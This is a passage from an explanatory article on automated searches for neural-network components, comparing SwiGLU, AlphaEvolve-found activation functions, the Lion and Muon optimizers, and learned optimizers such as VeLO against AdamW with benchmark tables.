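The symbol ⊗ means the layer multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, so one list controls how much of the other passes through. The layer is called SwiGLU when f is Swish and GEGLU when f is GELU. Dauphin and colleagues had designed the original gated linear unit by hand in 2016, with a sigmoid as f. Shazeer made the gated layers a third narrower to keep the total number of weights unchanged and the comparison fair.

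His experiment makes it possible to separate the gate's contribution from Swish's. Each model learned to fill in missing passages of text, and the table shows its log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Feed-forward layer | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.648 |
| Gate with ReLU | 1.645 |
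| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

SwiGLU improved on the plain ReLU layer by 0.041. A gate with no activation function improved on it by 0.029, and a gate with ReLU by 0.032, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from the gate. Replacing ReLU with Swish inside the gate added another 0.009, but this gain is uncertain because Shazeer found standard deviations of up to 0.01 when he repeated the shorter runs. Without a gate, Swish was slightly worse than ReLU. Shazeer had no theory of why the gated layers worked.

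Another small comparison suggests that the choice of ungated function matters little in language models. *activation fns*, a blog post from the open research group EleutherAI, compares functions in GPT-like models with about 100 million weights. ReLU, softsign, SELU and two lesser-known functions ended within 0.0012 bits per byte of one another. Nobody repeated the runs to measure the noise, and they were short, so a difference might still emerge later in training.

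The gate itself has transferred well. Narang and colleagues (2021) re-tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer and found that gated layers were among the few that helped. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) all use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma 3 (2025) uses GELU in the gate. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) use a modified SwiGLU that limits large values and fixes β at 1.702, which makes the function almost indistinguishable from GELU. A few developers prefer squared ReLU, which came from a different search. The wide use of Swish is therefore good evidence for gating, but poor evidence that Swish is better than GELU. Convention may explain much of the choice between them.

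### AlphaEvolve's activation functions

The 2017 search could only combine items from a predefined list. Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* by using AlphaEvolve. Starting from ReLU, it could propose any Python function that turned an array of numbers into another of the same size, under a cap on the number of arithmetic operations. They prompted the language model to act as a senior researcher on robustness and to justify each proposal mathematically.

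Vitvitskyi and colleagues also changed the fitness measure. Earlier searches rewarded accuracy on data like the training data, but they wanted functions that help a network cope with unfamiliar inputs. They put each candidate into a network with three layers of 64 units and trained it for 50 steps to approximate a mathematical function, such as a polynomial, a product of sine waves or an equation from Feynman's physics lectures. In one version, the network trained on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and was tested on inputs from 0.5 to 1. In another, it trained on inputs from 0 to 1 and was tested on inputs from −1 to 0. Fitness was the negative of the error on the test inputs.

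In a typical run, the search first rediscovered known functions such as Swish. This is weaker evidence than the 2017 rediscovery, since the language model's training data presumably included text about Swish. The search then produced combinations of familiar pieces, which best balanced lab score and transfer. Later candidates used statistics of the whole batch of examples instead of treating each number separately. Their lab scores kept improving as they fitted the peculiarities of the synthetic data, a clear case of meta-overfitting.

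To see what carried over, the team trained larger networks from scratch with eight of the new functions, along with GELU and ReLU. Two of the new functions took a simple form:

GELUSine(x) = GELU(x) + 0.1 · sin(x)

GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + sin(πx) / (2πx))

A third, the "turbulent" function, adds a ripple to a logarithmic curve, and the size of the ripple depends on the mean and spread of all the values passing through the layer. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the trials included two tasks with a built-in shift between training and test data. In CLRS-30, a network imitates textbook algorithms such as quicksort. It trained on inputs of length up to 16 and was tested on inputs of length 64. In the molecule task, a network predicts whether a compound blocks HIV replication, and the test compounds have structures unlike those in the training data. The score for this task is AUC, which is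 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Function | Lab error (×10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CLRS-30 | Molecules (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 0.756 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8% | 74.5% | 87.4% | 0.758 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8% | 73.9% | 88.7% | 0.776 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 0.765 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 0.755 |

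The turbulent function had less than a third of ReLU's error in the lab but scored 12.5 points lower than ReLU on ImageNet. The three new functions here ranked in the opposite order outside the lab. GELU-Sinc, with the weakest lab score of the three, did best overall. A search that chose the function with the highest lab score would have chosen the turbulent one.

The search aimed for generalisation but produced something that generalised badly, because the unseen interval was still part of the proxy task. A function can be good at continuing polynomials and physics equations beyond the range of its training data without being good at recognising photographs. Measuring fitness on shifted data protects against fitting one range of inputs too closely, but not against overfitting to one family of problems.

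GELU-Sinc beat ReLU by 2.5 points on CLRS-30 and by 0.02 in AUC on molecules, but differed little from it on images. GELU is a fairer baseline, since anyone can use it without a search. GELU-Sinc beat GELU by only 1.3 points on CLRS-30 and scored 0.6 points lower on ImageNet. Vitvitskyi and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary from run to run. They also picked GELU-Sinc as the best of their functions on the same four tasks they used to measure its advantage, so some of that advantage is probably luck. An independent trial on a fifth task would be better evidence than these scores.

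The sine waves may plausibly help because networks with ordinary activation functions can fit a repeating pattern within the range of their training data but cannot continue it outside that range. The search rewarded that kind of continuation. It found GELUSine on products of sine waves, where a sine term is an obvious addition. The constant 0.1 did better in the lab than most values the team drew at random, but that is little evidence that it is a good choice for other data. The 2017 search also found functions with periodic terms, cos(x) − x and min(x, sin(x)), which did respectably in some networks and fell behind in others.

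The reasons for the failures are less clear than Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest. They blame batch statistics, saying that all functions of this type do much worse on images. Their published code fits this explanation for the turbulent function. But Symmetric Phase-Flipped, another function in the same group, computes no batch statistics. It mixes each value with its neighbours in the layer and adds several fast oscillations. It scored 87.8% on CLRS-30, better than ReLU, but only 22.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A third function, Quaternion-Inspired, treats each value separately, as ReLU does, but takes dozens of lines of code. Complexity may explain the failures equally well, since Ramachandran and colleagues had already found that complicated functions did worse than simple ones.

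The language model's justifications did not help distinguish good functions from bad ones. The code for Symmetric Phase-Flipped includes a six-point theoretical argument for why it should handle unfamiliar data. The comments on GELU-Sinc are much more modest and mainly explain how it avoids two faults of an earlier attempt. Vitvitskyi and colleagues call the validity of such rationales questionable, though they think the comments can suggest hypotheses for people to test.

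### One function for all networks or one for each

Some researchers doubt that a universal activation function is the right goal. *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2020) found that functions evolved on CIFAR-10 also worked on CIFAR-100, and that some did well in a different architecture. But the best results came from evolving a function for each task.

Bingham and Miikkulainen, in *Efficient Activation Function Optimization through Surrogate Modeling*, tried to reduce the computation that such repeated searches need. They trained three kinds of image network with each of 2,913 activation functions and used the results to build a surrogate, a model that predicts a new function's performance without fully training a network. The surrogate compares functions using the distribution of their outputs and a description derived from the Fisher information matrix,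 which measures how strongly small changes in the weights would alter an untrained network's predictions. It then averages the recorded results of the three most similar functions. They used it to search a space of 425,896 functions for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found a sigmoid-shaped function that beat all the baselines. This was a surprise, because most designers had abandoned such shapes in favour of ReLU and its relatives.

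With the surrogate, a searched function no longer has to work everywhere, but the relation between its measurable properties and its eventual performance has to hold at least across the networks where people use the surrogate. *Evolving RL* (2025) makes a similar case for tailoring activation functions to their setting in reinforcement learning, where practitioners mostly inherited them from work on labelled data. SiLU is an exception, since its designers meant it for reinforcement learning and it later spread to images and text. The paper's system, EvolveAct, uses a language model to propose functions for each task.

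Arun Prakash A's experiments point the other way, towards a function that is useful well beyond the network that produced it. They involve no search over formulas. The function, FAct, is a sum of a constant and four sine and cosine waves:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁cos(x) + a₂cos(2x) + b₁sin(x) + b₂sin(2x)

Its five coefficients started at values that imitate GELU. A vision transformer with about 3 million weights then learned them along with its weights during ordinary training on ImageNet, with all layers sharing the same five. Five runs from different random starts arrived at nearly the same coefficients, which suggests that the function's shape reflects something about the task or the architecture rather than chance. Arun Prakash A then froze the coefficients and used them in new networks, keeping none of the old weights.

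In a new network of the same design on ImageNet, the frozen function scored 63.9%, against 62.5% for GELU. Further tests used three small transformers and an MLP-Mixer, an image network without the attention mechanism that defines transformers. Across four datasets, the function had the best average accuracy of the eleven tested in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 1.7 points. The exception was the MLP-Mixer on a collection of food photographs, where GELU scored about a point higher. As a control, Arun Prakash A froze the initial coefficients, which imitate GELU, and tested them in one of the transformer types. They did not reproduce the gains, so the learned shape matters and not just the use of sine waves.

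Tuning the baselines reduced this lead. When every function had its own learning rate and weight decay, chosen with the same search budget, the frozen function came first in 11 of the 16 combinations instead of 15. In the MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-100, HardSwish was more than three points behind under the common settings but ahead after tuning. This is a large change, since most margins in the comparison are about one point. It also weakens the earlier evidence from the untuned runs that SiLU is worse than ReLU.

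The ImageNet result has a different weakness, which is that GELU was the only baseline. ReLU had beaten GELU by two points on CIFAR-10 in the smaller vision transformer, so the gain on ImageNet might have been smaller against ReLU.

These trials also didn't test the usual concern about scale, which is whether a function found in a small network works in a larger one. The function was learned in a network with 3 million weights and tried in networks of the same size or about thirty times smaller. Language models have thousands of times more weights than any network in this study. FAct might cause problems at that scale because it repeats every 2π, so an input of 7 gives almost the same output as an input of 0.7. ReLU, GELU and Swish all keep growing for large positive inputs. Nearly all inputs fell within a limited range in the network that learned the function, but it isn't known whether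 they would in a much larger network.

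## Did Lion hold up as an optimizer?

Lion, the best-known optimizer to come out of a search, works on models thousands of times larger than those used in the search, but it is less clear whether it beats AdamW. The team that discovered Lion reported clear gains on images but no difference in prediction error on a very large text dataset. In outside trials on language models, it has mostly performed about as well as AdamW or somewhat worse. Its one dependable advantage is lower memory use, which follows directly from its formula.

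### The two update rules

At each step, AdamW does the following for every weight w with gradient g:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · (m / (√v + ε) + λw)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two running averages change, and usually equal 0.9 and 0.999. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. (AdamW also applies a correction that matters only early in training.) Lion keeps a single average:

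c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η · (sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so apart from the λw term, every weight moves by exactly η at each step. In AdamW, a weight with a steady gradient also moves by about η, because m/√v is close to 1 in size, but if the gradient keeps changing sign, m averages out to almost zero and the weight barely moves.

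Lion's steps are therefore larger on average, so it usually needs a learning rate η 3 to 10 times smaller than AdamW's. Each step also shrinks the weight by a fraction ηλ, so the weight decay coefficient λ has to rise as η falls to keep the shrinkage the same. For one vision transformer, Chen and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1 with AdamW, and η = 0.0001 and λ = 10 with Lion. Lion will perform poorly with AdamW's settings.

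The hand-designed optimizer signSGD already used only the sign of the gradient, and one version of it takes the sign of a running average. The search's main contribution was to use separate constants for the running average and the update. Lion's average m reaches back about 100 steps, but the current gradient still gets 10% of the weight in the next update. With a single constant of 0.99, it would get only 1%. Chen and colleagues tested single-constant versions, with 0.9 and with 0.99, on two sizes of vision transformer. Both versions did worse than AdamW on ImageNet, while Lion did better.

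### The search and its meta-overfitting

The search used image and text proxy tasks. The image proxy was a three-layer vision transformer trained on a tenth of ImageNet, with pictures reduced to 64×64 pixels. The text proxy was a two-layer transformer that read 32 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time from a vocabulary of 3,000. Each search used 100 TPU v2 chips for about three days. The team ran five searches starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program found, for a total of about 3,000 chip-days.

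Chen and colleagues tested how well the programs transferred by scoring those from 50 runs on larger meta-validation tasks. In one run, the score on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy peaked 15% of the way through the search. In another, it reached a higher peak about 90% of the way through. About half of the runs began to meta-overfit early, and a long tail of others did so much later. Runs that peaked later tended to produce programs that generalised better, which is partly to be expected, since a run that improves for longer has more time to reach a good score. The researchers could not tell from the fitness curve alone when to stop the search.

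The team therefore chose programs in stages. They tested promising candidates from the search on a task 10 times larger than the proxy, and only those that beat the baseline there moved on to a task 100 times larger than the proxy. This took much less compute than testing every candidate at full size, but the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxy, and so more than 100 times larger than the largest test.

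When the proxy used less training data, the search tended to find programs with stronger protection against overfitting. Shorter searches tended to find simple variants of AdamW, including near-copies of AdaGrad and AdaBelief, which people had already designed.

### From 21 statements to six

The raw program behind Lion has 21 statements. Software removed those that could not affect the program's outputs, such as one that stores the tangent of a constant in a variable that a later line overwrites. This left 12 statements, which people reduced to six.

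The researchers first deleted the clipping step, the arcsine and the hyperbolic cosine. Results did not get worse without the clipping and the arcsine, which barely changes small numbers. The software had kept the hyperbolic cosine because its result was one of the program's outputs, but the next training step replaces that value before using it.

Another group of statements squared m, took the square root and divided m by the result. Since √(m²) is the absolute value of m, this is a roundabout way to compute sign(m).

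The last simplification removed one of the two stored averages. The program used a function interp(x, y, a) = (1 − a)x + ay, and applied it twice to the gradient g and a stored value v. With the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, the two lines are

m = 0.1g + 0.9v

new v = −0.1g + 1.1m

Substituting the first line into the second gives

new v = −0.1g + 0.11g + 0.99v = 0.01g + 0.99v

This is an ordinary running average with a constant of 0.99. In general, the two constants multiply, so the program needs to store only v, which became Lion's m.

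Rounding the constants had a larger effect than it seems to. The second constant in the raw program was 1.109, and 0.9 × 1.109 is about 0.998. An average with that constant reaches back about 560 steps, compared with 100 for the rounded value that was published. Chen and colleagues later used 0.95 and 0.98 for language models, which shortens the memory to about 50 steps. They say a shorter memory makes training more stable.

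The search found Lion's unusual structure. People chose the building blocks, the starting program and the larger tests, worked out which parts of the structure mattered, and turned the fixed learning rate and weight decay into settings that users can tune.

### Where the discoverers found gains

Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the baseline optimizers as well as for Lion, so the baselines were not obviously weak. The table shows some of their results. Adafactor, the baseline for some of the largest models, is a hand-designed relative of Adam that uses less memory. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

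| Task | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.34% (AdamW) | 76.45% |
| ViT-B/16 vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy | 75.48% (AdamW) | 77.44% |
| ViT-L/16, first trained on 300 million images | 87.72% (AdamW) | 88.50% |
| BASIC-L, which matches images to text, ImageNet accuracy without ImageNet training | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Diffusion model, FID at 256×256 pixels | 4.7 (AdamW) | 4.1 |
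| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, average of 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |

With Lion, the diffusion model reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. Lion also did well on two smaller text collections. On one, a set of books, a model with 731 million weights learned twice as fast.

These gains did not appear everywhere. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, the difference was negligible. Lion did not clearly improve the base model of Imagen, Google's image generator, although it helped the model that enlarges the pictures. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, Lion and Adafactor had the same perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) throughout training, at all three sizes from 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights. Lion's models scored slightly higher on question-answering and similar tests, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity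 arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the dataset is huge and of high quality, which would mean that Lion helps least in the most expensive training runs.

The effect of model size is mixed. When Chen and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone, Lion's accuracy gain rose from 0.58 points for the smaller model to 1.96 for the larger. But among models first trained on Google's much larger image collections, the gain fell from 0.78 points at 305 million weights to 0.54 at 633 million and about 0.26 at 1.9 billion. Part of this decline may be because accuracy above 90% is hard to improve. The largest models were also trained on a bigger dataset and compared with a different baseline, so the trend is only suggestive.

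### PowerSign and AddSign

Lion did much better than earlier optimizers found by automated search when Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of vision transformer with strong data augmentation, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer. Bello, Zoph and colleagues had found the earlier optimizers, PowerSign and AddSign, with reinforcement learning in 2017. Both multiply the gradient by a larger factor when its sign matches that of its running average than when it doesn't.

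| Optimizer | ViT-S/16, ImageNet accuracy | ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| PowerSign | 77.36% | 78.95% |
| AddSign | 77.37% | 78.50% |
| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |

Chen and colleagues had an interest in Lion coming first, but one of them, Quoc Le, had also worked on PowerSign and AddSign. They attribute the weaker results of those two optimizers to the earlier search space, which combined a fixed list of ingredients into formulas of limited size. It could use a running average but could not change how the average was updated, and that update turned out to be the part of Lion that mattered. The comparison can't separate the effect of this limit from other differences, such as the larger tasks Chen and colleagues used to select Lion.

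### Trials by other groups

Four outside groups have compared Lion with AdamW on language models. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (*No Train No Gain*, 2023) gave every method the same amount of time on one GPU, up to 24 hours. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (*Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, 2025) trained the largest models. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2025) trained the most models, about 2,900, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. Wen, Hall and colleagues (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2026) tuned each optimizer most systematically.

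| Trial | Largest model trained with Lion (weights) | Tokens per batch | Lion against AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | 220 million | 0.1 to 0.2 million | Clearly worse on two of three test suites |
| Schlotthauer and colleagues | 2.7 billion | 4 million | Less training time, lower test scores |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 0.02 to 1 million | Ahead in some small models, behind in the largest |
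| Wen and colleagues | 520 million | at least 0.4 million | At most 5% slower, sometimes faster |

The worst results for Lion come from Kaddour and colleagues. They tuned each method by its error during training and ran each final configuration with three random seeds. They trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, for 24 hours. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 71.4 with Lion and 77.9 with AdamW. On the harder SuperGLUE, it scored 57.2 with Lion and 57.9 with AdamW, a difference well within the noise. On following written instructions, a second model, T5, scored 33.7 with Lion and 39.5 with AdamW. Kaddour and colleagues describe the BERT results as about the same, which fits SuperGLUE but not GLUE.

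These gaps are not strong evidence against Lion. It was unstable in one common number format, so the team had to switch formats to compare the BERT models. Even then, its GLUE scores after six hours had a standard deviation of 13.7 points. The version of Lion printed in the paper lists a weight-decay constant but never applies it. This may only be an error in the write-up, but if the code also omitted weight decay, that could explain part of the deficit.

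Schlotthauer and colleagues trained a larger model with a batch size that should suit Lion. They compared up to 365 combinations of settings for each optimizer and architecture on models with 50 million weights, then used scaling rules to transfer the best settings to models with 2.7 billion. They had checked that Lion's best learning rate stayed the same across model widths under these rules, though Lion worked well only in a narrow range of learning rates. Lion improved fastest at first and finished in the least time, but it fell behind later in training. AdamW scored best on every final comparison of test performance. The group lacked the resources to repeat the runs, and they took weight decay and the β constants from the original papers instead of tuning them.

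Semenov and colleagues show that Lion's rank depends heavily on the set-up. In models with 124 million weights, Lion did badly with small batches but moved slightly ahead of AdamW with large ones. It also beat AdamW when the learning rate rose over the first 8,000 steps of training instead of the usual 2,000. But with a model of 720 million weights, Lion fell behind again, even with batches of a million tokens. Lion also needed a new learning rate whenever the model grew, which matters to a team that can afford only one large run. AdamW's best settings stayed the same between 124 and 210 million weights.

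Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the error by more than a small threshold, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did so for every optimizer, at several model sizes and amounts of data. Then they expressed each result as a speedup:

speedup = tokens AdamW would need to reach the same error / tokens the other optimizer used

On this measure, Lion was never more than 5% slower than AdamW and was sometimes slightly faster. Its disadvantage grew with model size between 130 and 520 million weights, and the team did not test it at 1.2 billion. Schlotthauer and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Zhao and colleagues that went up to 1.2 billion and found little difference between the optimizers.

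The better-tuned trials suggest that Lion is nearly as good as AdamW on language models and probably not better. This conflicts only slightly with its discoverers' results, since they also found no difference in perplexity on their largest text dataset. None of the four groups tested image classification or diffusion, where Lion's reported gains were largest. The evidence that Lion is better for vision transformers still comes mainly from its discoverers.

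### Batch size and tuned baselines

Batch size matters more for Lion than for AdamW. A batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. Suppose the true gradient of some weight is a tenth as large as the standard deviation of the noise. The sign of the estimate is then right only 54% of the time, but a sign-based update still takes a full step. If the batch is 100 times larger, the noise falls by a factor of ten and the sign is right 84% of the time. Lion's running average also reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the problem. Noise affects AdamW less because m/√v shrinks when gradients fluctuate.

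In Chen and colleagues' experiments on ViT-B/16, AdamW worked best with 256 images per batch and Lion with 4,096. At 32,000 images, Lion led by 77.9% to 75.4%. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to spread training over many chips, because each chip needs enough examples to work on. But the main comparisons on vision transformers used 4,096 images for both optimizers, which was the best size for Lion and 16 times the best size for AdamW, at least in this model. Some of Lion's lead may therefore come from the batch size. A fully tuned baseline would use the batch size that works best for AdamW.

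Lion works best with large batches, but the search can't have selected for this directly, because both proxies used batches of only 64. It seems to have been luck that Lion suited the way large laboratories train. Its discoverers expect no advantage with batches smaller than 64.

The outside trials show that batch size is only part of the explanation. Schlotthauer and colleagues used batches of 4 million tokens, and AdamW still had better test scores than Lion. Semenov and colleagues found that larger batches helped Lion at 124 million weights but did not fix its poor results at 720 million.

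Tuning can easily produce differences as large as those in dispute. Wen and colleagues doubled the training speed of a model with 100 million weights by changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe for training GPT-3. Several papers had used this recipe as their baseline when they reported that new optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW, so a better learning rate for AdamW might have erased the whole advantage.

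Giving both optimizers the same settings is no fairer. Wen and colleagues found that Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. Error curves can also cross late in training, when the learning rate falls towards zero, so an early lead, such as Lion's in the trial by Schlotthauer and colleagues, is weak evidence of the final result.

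### Muon, designed by people

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and it has since become the most prominent rival to AdamW for language models. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and Σ contains the amount of stretching along each one. Muon averages the gradient matrices over time, as Lion does with single gradients, and then replaces the result by an approximation of

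UVᵀ

which sets every amount of stretching to 1. Taking the sign of a number does much the same thing, since it keeps the direction and discards the size. Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which is faster than computing U, Σ and V exactly. It leaves the model's first and last layers to a different rule.

Lion's search couldn't have found Muon, because the functions available to it included dot products and norms but not matrix multiplication. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space was biased towards familiar optimizers and lacked the operations for more advanced ones. Those missing operations turned out to be useful in small language models. In models of up to 520 million weights, Wen and colleagues found that optimizers that use the matrix structure were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while those that treat each weight separately, including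 Lion, stayed close to AdamW's speed.

However, Muon's own gain shrinks with scale. In the same trials, its speed fell from as much as 1.4 times AdamW's in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. These speeds are measured in tokens rather than time, and even an efficient implementation of a matrix-based optimizer can take up to 10% longer per step, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain. The larger models trained with Muon also did no better than those trained with AdamW on ten standard tests, averaging 67.0% against 67.2%.

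Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 runs, and it predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. That is a long extrapolation from models of at most 1.2 billion. The prediction also assumes about 20 tokens per weight, which a 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model recommended for getting the most from a fixed amount of computation. Many developers train on much more data per weight, and in models of up to 520 million weights, Muon's speedup grew with the amount of data. Two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, gained even more from extra data and overtook Muon.

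Semenov and colleagues rank Muon lower. Their best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, both hand-designed variations on AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, since most of Semenov and colleagues' thoroughly tuned runs used small batches, where methods that average out noise do well. They also argue that the learning rates in the runs at 720 million weights were too low. If they are right, the evidence that Lion does badly at this size is also weaker, although Semenov and colleagues say they retuned Lion's learning rate to make it work there.

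Results for Muon suggest that an optimizer that does poorly at scale can sometimes be fixed. The original Muon got worse relative to AdamW as models grew, partly because it did not apply weight decay to most of the network. Semenov and colleagues found that a version with weight decay throughout did much better and performed consistently in all their settings. Moonshot AI used another variant, MuonClip, to train its large language model Kimi K2 (2025). This shows that a form of Muon can work at a scale far beyond the benchmarks, but it does not show how much Moonshot gained from using it.

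Muon, which was designed by hand, also lost most of its measured advantage as models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. This makes it harder to blame Lion's weakness at scale on its having been found by a search. People who develop optimizers also test their ideas mostly on small models, so they too rely on a proxy for performance at scale, even if they try far fewer candidates.

### Who uses Lion

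Chen and colleagues report that Google used Lion in the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click. They don't say how much it helped, and the trials above include no outside account of it. MosaicML, now part of Databricks, trained its openly released language models MPT-7B and MPT-30B with Lion in 2023, according to their model cards. This shows that people who did not discover Lion were willing to use it for expensive runs.

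Lion did not become the standard, though. Ranganath (2026) still describes AdamW as the reference method for most training in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models. Wen and colleagues say developers have not adopted the newer optimizers at scale, with Kimi K2 as the notable exception.

The best argument for Lion is that it uses less memory. By Ranganath's count, a typical training run with AdamW needs up to 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and running averages. Lion doesn't store v, which takes up four of those bytes, so it saves about 4 gigabytes for every billion weights. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, AdamW needed at least 16 TPU v4 chips to train ViT-B/16 with a large batch, while Lion needed only 8. Lion's simpler arithmetic also made their training steps 2 to 15% faster.

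Lion's design guarantees its memory saving regardless of the data or model size, which isn't true of a gain in accuracy. The saving matters less to large laboratories, because they often divide the running averages among many chips and have little left to save on each one. Adafactor and Adam-mini, which were designed by hand, also save memory. For someone whose model barely fits on the available hardware, Lion may be good enough because it roughly matches AdamW.

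### What LLM-driven search could change

Lion is the only optimizer found by automated search in either of the two large benchmarks, by Semenov and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. Optimizers found by LLM-driven search do not appear to have been tested comparably yet, so it is too early to say whether they transfer better than Lion.

Such a search would remove one of Lion's limits, because a language model can write matrix operations that aren't on a predefined list. It might also allow better proxies. Each of the searches for Lion used about 7,200 chip-hours to score 20,000 to 30,000 programs. If a language model needed only 1,000 candidates to make similar progress, the same budget would allow about seven hours each instead of 20 minutes. In the selection model described earlier, a proxy that predicts the target task better helps more than a longer list of candidates.

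But seven hours on one old chip is far from a full training run. The researchers would also have to tune each candidate's learning rate and weight decay, or risk rejecting good optimizers that need unusual settings. Lion might have been rejected this way if its program had not been free to evolve its own constants, since it does badly with AdamW's. Tuning each extra setting multiplies the number of runs per candidate, and trying just five learning rates would leave less than an hour and a half for each run.

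## Do learned update rules work beyond their training tasks?

A learned optimizer is a trained neural network, so like any other network it can fail on new tasks. VeLO, the one trained with the most computation so far, did well on small models but fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights. Newer learned optimizers, after a few hours of training on tiny pictures, can stably train models with 1.3 billion weights, partly because their designers went back to hand-written formulas for some of the work. In reinforcement learning, the discovered rule determines how an agent learns from rewards, and one such rule, stored as network weights, has worked on games it was not trained on.

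### How a learned optimizer works

AdamW is a fixed formula with a few constants. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small network U:

w ← w − U(g, m, v, …; θ)

The symbols are those of AdamW's formula, except that θ stands for the optimizer's own weights. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) describes the usual design, in which each of the model's weights gets its own copy of one small network. The optimizer can therefore, in principle, run on a model of any size.

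Finding a good θ is called meta-training. It works roughly like this:

1. Pick a practice task and a fresh model with random weights.
2. Shift θ by a small random amount ε, once in each direction, to get two slightly different optimizers.
3. Train the model with both for some number of steps and record the error L.
4. Move θ towards the version that did better.

Averaged over many random shifts, the estimated gradient is

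ε · (L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)) / (2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the shifts. This method, evolution strategies, needs only the errors from the two runs. The ordinary alternative is to trace the effect of θ backwards through every training step, but over long runs those gradients tend to explode or vanish.

### Long runs and large models

Each estimate takes whole training runs, or long stretches of them, so the practice tasks have to use little compute. These tasks serve as the proxy tasks for this kind of search and are usually short and small.

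Short practice runs are a problem because errors build up. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write the distance between the model's weights at step m and their ideal values as a sum over all earlier mistakes:

distance at step m ≈ C₀ε₀ + C₁ε₁ + … + Cₘ₋₁εₘ₋₁

In this formula, ε₀, ε₁ and so on are the errors in individual updates, and each C describes how much an error has grown or shrunk by step m. If errors grew by 0.1% per step, for example, an early error would be about seven times its original size after 2,000 steps, and the optimizer might still work. After 50,000 steps, the error would be more than 10²¹ times its original size.

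Meta-training concentrates on the early part of a run. Practice runs normally start from a new random model, so all of them include the first hundred steps and few reach the last hundred. Designers also tend to favour short runs. If run lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 2,000 steps, a common choice, half the runs end before step 450.

Model size causes a different problem. Each output of a wider layer sums more terms, so weight changes of the same size have a larger combined effect. Hand-designed optimizers such as AdamW have this problem too, and their users lower the learning rate to compensate. A learned optimizer that sets its own step sizes has to adjust them correctly for widths it wasn't trained on.

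### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve these problems with a much larger and more varied set of practice tasks. They generated tasks by sampling the type of network, its dimensions, its activation function and the dataset, then altered some further, for example by changing the numerical precision. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs and used roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. The Celo2 paper later estimated that this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

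VeLO uses a small network, with only four units in each of its two hidden layers, to compute the update for each weight of the model being trained. A larger recurrent network, with one copy per block of weights, generates the small network's weights. The larger network also receives the current training error and the fraction of the run completed, which lets VeLO set its own learning-rate schedule. VeLO learned to start with small steps, increase them, and shrink them again near the end, as people do when they set schedules by hand.

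The main test was 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour on one chip. VeLO trained faster than Adam on all 83, although Metz and colleagues tried 15 learning rates for Adam and tuned nothing for VeLO. On about half the tasks, it was more than four times as fast. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a more flexible relative of AdamW, on over 85% of the tasks, even after 1,000 trials per task to tune NAdamW's settings.

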